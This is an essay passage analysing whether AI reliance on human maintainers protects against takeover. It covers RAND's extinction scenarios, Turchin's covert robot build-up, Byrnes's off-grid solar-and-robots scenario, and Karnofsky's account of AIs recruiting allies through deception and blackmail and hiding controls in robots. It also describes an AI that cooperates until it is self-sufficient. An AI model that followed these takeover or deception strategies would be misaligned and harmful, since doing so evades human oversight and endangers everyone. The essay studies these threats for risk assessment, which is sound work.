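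An AI may not need to survive without human maintainers for every extinction method, however. According to The Sociable, the RAND report lists three minimum capabilities for the climate scenario, and this isn't one of them. Vermeer explains that some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. If an AI could get enough of these gases released while people were still running the factories, the warming would continue after the AI had lost power. This would take an enormous amount of gas, a few hundred megatons, and the AI would have to hide the release from international monitoring. Even so, the scenario conflicts with Vermeer's claim that an extinction attempt would fail without all four capabilities.

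Critics of the RAND report argue that it asked the wrong question, because an AI could first take control by force or manipulation and then cause extinction by any method, as slowly as it liked. Conquerors seldom take power by killing everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants.

The comparison is loose, because the German army had already overrun much of the country. But it shows why a conqueror has little need to manage without maintainers. The occupiers relied on Dutch workers to keep the country running, and an AI that had taken control could rely on people in the same way.

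### Robots in one country

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that an AI without robots could kill everyone and itself, or rule the world by enslaving people. In his view, only an AI that wanted to rule a world without people would need robots and factories that worked without human help.

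Many stories about AI takeover get around this problem with nanotechnology, microscopic machines that copy themselves and could quickly replace both human workers and ordinary computers. Turchin instead imagines an AI takeover in a world where neither nanotechnology nor vastly superhuman intelligence is possible. The AI secretly takes power in one country through human puppets and has robots there build more robots. It attacks the rest of the world only once it can manage without human workers.

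Turchin suggests that the robots might take around a year to build and that chip factories would be the hardest part. A year seems far too short, since Turchin also thinks the robotic economy would have to grow to about the size of today's world economy. The AI would also be most vulnerable while building it. Other countries might notice the construction and attack its data centres or power supply, and people can go without electricity much longer than an AI can.

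### One solar panel and two robots

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses an old scenario in which a small team builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within a very short time. In a comment exchange about how small an AI's first foothold could be, an opponent argued that an AI couldn't just dispose of people, because its robots, solar cells and chips depended on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months.

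Byrnes asked the opponent to imagine that everyone on Earth had died, leaving one AI as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months, given that solar cells can last 30 years and GPUs reportedly last for decades.

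The opponent replied that power stations would fail, leaving the AI without electricity within two weeks at most. The opponent's only evidence was two online forum threads. The estimate is still reasonable for most grids, but it doesn't apply to an AI with its own solar panel. When Byrnes pointed this out, the opponent admitted overlooking the panel and agreed that such an AI could rebuild industry from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

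The opponent may have conceded too much, since the inverter and battery would probably fail long before the solar panel. Byrnes mentions that many home systems also shut down when the grid does. A skilled electrician could rewire one using car batteries and salvaged parts, and Byrnes reasonably expects the AI's robots to manage this too. But an AI without robots couldn't do the rewiring, so the panel would stay disconnected.

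The power needed depends on how large the AI is. An AI that ran on a single chip and used 1 kilowatt in total would need about 7 kilowatts of solar panels at the average output assumed earlier, which could fit on the roof of a large house. The 40 servers needed for one stage of the DeepSeek V3 deployment described earlier would use about 200 kilowatts, which takes more than 1,300 kilowatts of panels. Such deployments serve many users at once, and a single copy can run on far fewer chips. Byrnes expects human-level AI to need much less computing power than the opponent expects, which makes an off-grid start look easier.

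The robots are the other essential assumption. Byrnes notes that even clumsy robots costing about $20,000 can vacuum, make coffee and cook under remote control. But with only two of them, a single accident could be disastrous. Suppose that each working robot builds b new ones a year, and that the AI permanently loses λ robots a year for each one it has. If b is greater than λ and the losses are independent, the chance that a group starting with k robots eventually dies out is

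(λ/b)^k

If each robot builds two others a year and lasts one year on average, a group that starts with two robots has a 25 per cent chance of dying out, and one that starts with ten has a 0.1 per cent chance. If robots break faster than they can build replacements, the group is certain to die out, whatever its starting size. Sceptics of the scavenging idea worry about this case, because a robot made from old car parts may be less precise than the one that built it, and the building work wears out the older robot.

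If the robots multiplied, they would eventually need new chips. Byrnes thinks the AI could make them more simply than people do. Today's factories print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. Electron beams can draw finer patterns with much simpler machines, but too slowly to be profitable. An AI with plenty of time could fill huge warehouses with these machines. Nobody has tried to run a chip industry this way, and the machines would also need pure materials, vacuum pumps and maintenance.

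Both sides of the exchange can be right, because they describe different cases. An AI that relies on the grid and has no robots would stop running soon after its human maintainers stopped working. One with an off-grid power supply and a few good robots might have years to learn. The second AI needs far less than a fully automated economy, and it could probably order much of the equipment before anyone knew what it was for. The main obstacle in 2026 is that robots are still too slow and unreliable to work unsupervised. The protection that comes from an AI's dependence on people could therefore weaken well before robots are common enough to replace most workers.

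### Catastrophes the argument doesn't prevent

The argument applies best to an AI that intends to survive and kills everyone in a sudden attack. It is much less reassuring about an AI that takes control while people keep working. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AIs without bodies might do this. They could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment later. These allies would buy property and rent servers in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to see what was going on. Other people could build robots for the AIs without realising the robots had hidden controls.

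Throughout this story, people would keep repairing power lines and replacing servers because it was their job. If they found out what was happening, they could in theory stop. But the AIs' electricity might come from the same grid as everyone else's, so cutting it off could also shut down hospitals, water pumps and mobile phones. Workers would also have to agree on when to act, and some might believe that the AI was harmless or would reward them. In the exchange with Byrnes, the opponent expected a successful takeover to look something like Stalin's rise in the Soviet Union, which relied on patience, alliances and an existing state where other people did the practical work.

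Gradually replacing human workers would remove the protection altogether. A commenter on *One does not simply replace the humans* argued that an unfriendly AI would cooperate while it was useful to do so, and would repeatedly check whether it had become self-sufficient enough to stop. People could learn little about its intentions from its good behaviour in the meantime. A second commenter added that people might spend a while without power over their own future before they died.

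*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would be the best solution to almost none of a superintelligence's problems. It points out that a chess program now plays better alone than with a human partner, and that doctors working with AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI does by itself. These examples involve thinking rather than physical work, so they are little help in judging who would mend a coolant pipe next year. They are more relevant to a later stage, when robots can do the physical work too.

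The supplement also points out that happy, healthy and free people are rarely the most efficient solution. An AI that needed maintenance workers would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but not necessarily to treat them well. It also wouldn't need everybody. If tens of millions of people sustain today's AI, as Cotra guesses, they make up less than 1 per cent of the world's population.

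An AI would find it hard to spare only the workers who maintain its infrastructure. A pandemic would infect electricians along with everyone else, and survivors might flee or stay at home with their families. The AI's dependence on maintenance is therefore some protection against attacks that would bring down society, even if they left many people alive. It offers little protection against a disaster that killed millions in one region while the AI's data centres, suppliers and power stations kept operating elsewhere.

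An AI could also misjudge how much it depends on people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Impacts post described an AI just capable enough to seize a large share of the world's computing, communications and power, but not capable enough to think through the consequences. It does terrible damage, then later needs maintenance when nobody is left to do it. The commenter compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. Others replied that an AI able to kill everyone would surely foresee such an obvious problem, though one of them admitted that AI systems so far have failed in very inhuman ways.

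The mistake might not be obvious. In Cotra's uncertain period, nobody knows whether the last few human jobs are essential, and an AI would be just as unsure. Equipment can also keep running for months after maintenance stops, which would make an early test look like a success. And most published reliability figures come from systems that people repair. An AI that applied them to unmaintained equipment could expect the two pumps in the first section to run for centuries, when they would last only a few years without their crew.
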